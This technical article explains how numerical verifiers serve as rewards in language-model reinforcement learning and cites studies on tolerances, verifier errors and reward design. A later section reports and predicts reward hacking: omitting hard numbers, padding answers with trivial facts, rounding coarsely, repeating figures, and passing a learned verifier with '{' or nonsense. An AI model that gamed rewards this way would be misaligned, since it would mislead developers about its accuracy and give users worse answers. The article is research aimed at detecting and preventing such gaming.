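Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model answers the battery question four times and gives the grid energy as 46.7 kWh twice and 46.2 kWh twice. With a tolerance of 0.5%, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, so the model learns to divide by 0.9. With a tolerance of 5%, every answer gets a reward of 1, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing about the formula.

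### From verdicts on claims to one reward

A technical answer contains many claims, but GRPO needs a single reward for it. A developer could use the share of claims that the verifier accepts, or subtract the rejected claims from the accepted ones. Suppose the verifier accepts five of the seven numbers it has to check in the battery answer, rejects 46.2 kWh and abstains on 250 Wh/kg:

| Version of the answer | Accepted, share of all claims | Accepted, share without abstentions | Accepted minus rejected |
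|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 5 of 7 (71%) | 5 of 6 (83%) | 4 |
| Without the grid energy | 5 of 6 (83%) | 5 of 5 (100%) | 5 |
| With the correct 46.7 kWh | 6 of 7 (86%) | 6 of 6 (100%) | 6 |
| Only "the pack is rated at 400 V" | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 |

Both shares give full marks to the answer that states only the voltage. If abstentions don't count, deleting the wrong figure also scores the same as correcting it. Subtraction ranks the four versions sensibly, although it favours long answers.

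It is hard to score the verifier's abstentions fairly. If they count as failures, the model loses reward for correct figures that no source covers. If they count as zero, the model isn't penalized for wrong figures that the verifier can't check.

A single reward also doesn't show which number was wrong. If the battery answer scores 4 and its group averages 3, training makes the whole answer more likely, including the incorrect 46.2 kWh. The mistake should still become rarer over time, because answers without it tend to score higher, but this takes longer when each answer contains many other claims. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) proposes a reward that combines the correctness of the final answer with a language model's judgements of whether the evidence supports each sentence of the reasoning.

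Number checks can't measure clarity or relevance, so these need a separate score. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained a model to write long factual answers with the reward

F ÷ (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μQ,

where T is the number of claims in the answer and F is the number that web search supports. Q is 1 if a language-model judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and overall quality count. Every claim without support lowers the first term, so this reward would probably penalise a correct 46.7 kWh that no web page states.

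### Would human raters do better?

A developer could instead ask people which answers they prefer. People can judge relevance and clarity directly, without a formula for combining verdicts. But few raters will redo every calculation, and Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that checking facts by hand costs $4 per answer. Precise-looking figures may also sway raters, as numerals swayed readers of tweets in the experiment by Peters and colleagues.

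Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measured whether a model's explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. They chose 40 answers to competition-level mathematics problems and recruited 19 undergraduates who had passed a test in mathematics and reading. Each student judged eight answers without the explanation and eight with it. The students were right 83.6% of the time without it and 80.9% with it, a difference of about four judgements out of 152 in each condition, which could easily be chance. The explanations did not help the students, but did not clearly mislead them. The study did not vary how precise the numbers looked.

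Language-model raters that answered without first reasoning seemed to benefit much more, improving from 55.0% to 84.8%. But half of the 40 answers were ones that such raters had misjudged without an explanation, so the 55.0% was low by design.

Training on preferences may make errors harder to spot. Zhu and colleagues followed a small model, Tulu 3.1 8B, through its training and had language models rate its answers to school arithmetic problems. They looked at wrong answers that the raters had accepted when shown only the answer. When the raters also read the explanations, they caught 71.7% of these errors from the model before preference training and 60.2% from the model after it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training made the explanations of wrong answers more fluent.

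Judges built from language models can also be misled. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 14 models rejected wrong answers about 13 percentage points less often on average when a plausible explanation was added. Two of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected wrong answers more often.

Telling raters which claims are doubtful seems to help. When Zhu and colleagues rewrote explanations of factual answers to flag claims that a stronger model had disputed, language-model raters judged the answers more accurately on both sets of questions. A developer could show human raters the result of the check on each number and ask them to judge everything else.

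### When does stating a number pay?

Suppose the reward is +1 for an accepted number, −1 for a rejected one and 0 for leaving the number out. If the model has a probability p of being right and the verifier is perfect, the expected reward for stating the number is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

This is positive only if p is above 50%. The model doesn't have to compute p, because training reinforces whichever choice gets a higher average reward over many similar questions.

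Now suppose that the verifier accepts 90% of correct values and 30% of wrong ones, and rejects the rest. The probability that it accepts the number is

0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.6p,

and the expected reward is 2(0.3 + 0.6p) − 1 = 1.2p − 0.4. Stating a number now pays whenever p is above one third. With p at 40%, the model gains 0.08 on average for a number that is usually wrong.

A larger penalty for rejected numbers raises the threshold. If the penalty is c, stating a number pays when the chance of acceptance is above c ÷ (1 + c):

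| Penalty for a rejected number | Confidence needed, perfect verifier | Confidence needed, verifier that accepts 90% and 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 75% |
| 9 | 90% | never pays |

A penalty of 1.5 restores the 50% threshold. But a penalty of 9, which a developer might choose for medical doses, would teach the model to state no numbers, because even a value that is certainly right has a 10% chance of rejection, which is enough to cancel the expected gain from stating it.

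The threshold is different if the reward is the share of claims accepted. With a perfect verifier, adding a number raises the expected share only if p is above the share the answer already has, and a mistake lowers the reward more when the rest of the answer is more accurate. For example, a model whose other numbers are 95% accurate would gain by leaving out one that is 90% likely to be right.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied how a verifier's errors affect training when the model has to answer every question. They define J as the share of correct answers the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. In the example above, J is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. If b is the probability of a wrong answer, they derive for GRPO that

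rate of change of b = −η (J ÷ σ) b²(1 − b)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Wrong answers become rarer if J is positive and more common if it is negative. As long as J is positive, verifier errors slow learning down without changing where it ends. When they added random errors to the rewards of a model learning to write Python, its accuracy rose or fell with the sign of J, as predicted.

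In practice, training stops after a fixed time, so slower learning can still mean a worse model. *Checking the Checkers* reports that in one of these comparisons, with J at 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejects and 14.6 when most were false accepts, compared with 20.8 without errors. J alone also doesn't determine whether a model will prefer silence, which depends on the penalty and both acceptance rates, not just the difference between the rates.

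### What a model learns from a generous tolerance

The prediction that errors only slow learning assumes that they are random. A tolerance isn't random, since it accepts every wrong value close to the right one. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Only the exact answer was correct, but some of the verifiers also accepted near misses. After 500 training steps, they tested each model with 16 attempts at each of 500 new sums:

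| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B, exact answers | OLMo3-7B, exact answers |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Also accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Also accepts errors below 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Also accepts errors below 100% | 66.9% | 50.8% |

A 10% tolerance harmed training much more than accepting half of all wrong answers at random. By about step 50, almost every wrong answer was close enough to pass. Nearly all answers then got the same reward, so the model had very little to learn from. It couldn't exploit random acceptance in the same way, because every wrong answer was equally likely to pass.

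Training with a verifier that accepted errors on only one side of the correct value gave even worse results, especially with OLMo, although this verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start. Egashira and colleagues suggest that it trained the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate. A verifier that applies "at least" too loosely could have a similar effect.

Models that already give nearly correct answers may need a very narrow tolerance. In a test with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, accuracy fell during training at every tolerance except the smallest, 0.01%, and even then it stopped improving.

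The sums had exact answers, so every near miss was an error. In technical answers, a model can safely learn to be accurate only to within rounding, but a tolerance wide enough to hide a wrong method is dangerous. A tolerance can also be too wide for large whole numbers. *Checking the Checkers* reports an audit of mathematics verifiers in which one accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more.

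Occasional exact checks can undo much of this damage. When Egashira and colleagues used the exact verifier once every ten steps, the models mostly recovered, though more slowly than with exact checks throughout. A developer could therefore run a compute-heavy recalculation on only a tenth of the training steps.

### Correct numbers that the verifier rejects

False rejects usually do less damage than false accepts, because they don't reward a wrong method. Models can also learn to avoid them. When Egashira and colleagues rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. But a model can't adapt if the verifier rejects every answer on a subject, which might happen with calculations whose formula the verifier never finds.

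Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, examined programs that use fixed rules to compare an answer with a reference. More than 99% of the answers these programs accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of the correct answers to mathematics problems. They can treat equivalent answers, such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes", as different. On general science questions, one widely used program accepted only 47% of correct answers.

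Such a program could make a model stop giving numbers. Suppose it accepts 47% of correct values and no wrong ones. If the reward is +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, even a value that is certainly right earns 0.47 − 0.53 = −0.06 on average, so the model always does better on average by leaving the value out. J is still positive, at 0.47. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the model always had to give an answer, so this problem could not arise.

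One remedy is to have a small language model recheck each rejected answer. This raised the average mathematics score of a model trained by Huang and colleagues from 55.0 to 57.3, but training took 25.7% longer. On science questions, the gain was 3.6 points. *TinyV* (2025) also found that correct answers were being rejected, mostly where the answer or the reference contained ordinary language. According to the summary of that work in *Checking the Checkers*, 38.5% of about 226,000 rejected answers were correct, and a second check added 2.6 to 2.8 points but made each training step take 6% longer.

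A second check run only on rejected numbers can add false accepts but can't remove any. Converting units in code first would leave fewer numbers to recheck.

### Raising the reward without better numbers

Chen and colleagues tested several versions of their reward on Llama 3.1 8B. They first trained the model to imitate the most accurate of ten sampled answers to each question. This raised the share of supported claims from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5, because choosing by accuracy alone favoured answers with fewer claims.

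Reinforcement learning then produced a different problem:

| Reward | Supported claims, share | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and quality | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
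| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model trained on accuracy and detail scored best on accuracy and worst on usefulness. It had learned to add true statements that had little to do with the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in an early experiment called him an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

The detail term can't fully explain the difference between the second and third rows. At the low weight, going from 30 to 38 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward, so chance differences between training runs may have contributed. The accuracy term also slightly favours longer answers. The 1 in T + 1 prevents division by zero, but it also means that an answer with one supported claim scores 0.5 and one with 50 supported claims scores 0.98. This may be why the number of supported claims rose even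 when accuracy was the only reward.

These were claims of all kinds. Numerical claims give a model further ways to raise its reward, though most of these ways have only been predicted, not observed. For example, a model that can't decide between 46.2 and 46.7 kWh could write "50 kWh". If the verifier treats this as rounded to the nearest ten, it will accept any true value from 45 to 55. The model could also repeat the battery's capacity as 60,000 Wh and 216 MJ. That would raise the original answer's score (accepted minus rejected claims) from 4 to 6, as much as correcting the grid energy would.

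| Way to gain | Status | Countermeasure | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out hard numbers | observed for facts in general | reward the answer for covering the numbers it needs | someone has to list those numbers for each question |
| Adding trivial numbers | observed for facts in general | count only relevant numbers, or score relevance separately | a relevance judge can be wrong and may penalise useful context |
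| Widening ranges | predicted | use the interval score | the true value must be known |
| Rounding coarsely | predicted | require a certain number of digits | the model may give more digits than the inputs justify |
| Splitting or repeating a fact | predicted | link the claim records and count each quantity once | the extractor may merge different quantities, such as gross and usable capacity |
| Giving numbers that nobody can check | predicted | subtract a little for abstentions | the model loses reward for correct but unpublished figures |
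| Staying just inside the tolerance | observed on sums | narrow the tolerance or add occasional exact checks | more false rejects or more computing |

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the first of these countermeasures. Its reward combines the accuracy of the claims, the share of expected facts that the answer includes, and overall quality. The expected facts are those the original model knows and can state correctly. This avoids searching the web during training, but the reward may give little credit for a number the original model didn't know.

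A model can also learn to exploit flaws in the verifier itself. Huang and colleagues trained a small language model to recognise correct answers, which improved its score on a fixed test. When they used it as a reward, the model in training began passing after about 450 steps by writing a single "{" or a long string of nonsense, and accuracy then collapsed. A different verifier, which gives a verdict without writing any reasoning, did not have this problem in the same kind of training.

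The judge that scores quality is open to similar attacks. *Checking the Checkers* describes training on medical questions, with a weak judge grading the answers against a list of criteria. Among the criteria that the judge newly credited, the share that the answers did not meet rose from 39% to 65% during training.

Models don't always find a verifier's weaknesses. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models from three families on programming tasks whose tests let some faulty programs pass, and wrong solutions did not become more common. The faulty programs that earned reward were concentrated on tasks that a check before training could have identified. Models probably find near misses in arithmetic much more easily, since a model still learning to add produces them anyway.

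### Why results from mathematics may not carry over

Most of the evidence comes from problems with one final answer and a known reference value. On these problems, the model can't improve its score by leaving out the answer or adding easier ones. In a long technical answer, the model chooses which numbers to state, and the verifier has to find most of the reference values itself. Like VeriFin, the verifier may often have to abstain.

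The range of models is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in *Checking the Checkers* that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Some of these models improve on well-known tests whatever the reward. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Models from other families gained little or got worse with random rewards. One possible explanation is that the problems were in Qwen's training data. A small gain on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a numerical verifier works.

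Egashira and colleagues isolated the effect of tolerance, but they used simple sums and deliberately introduced verifier errors. Chen and colleagues used long answers, but they didn't report results for numbers separately. They also measured success with a version of the same automatic fact-checker that had supplied the reward, and no human checked the results.

A direct test would use technical questions with reference values that are withheld from the training verifier. The researchers would need to report how many of the required numbers each answer gives and how many of those are right. They should also compare the training reward with the score on the withheld values throughout training. If the reward keeps rising while that score stays flat, this suggests that the model is learning to pass the verifier's checks rather than to answer correctly.
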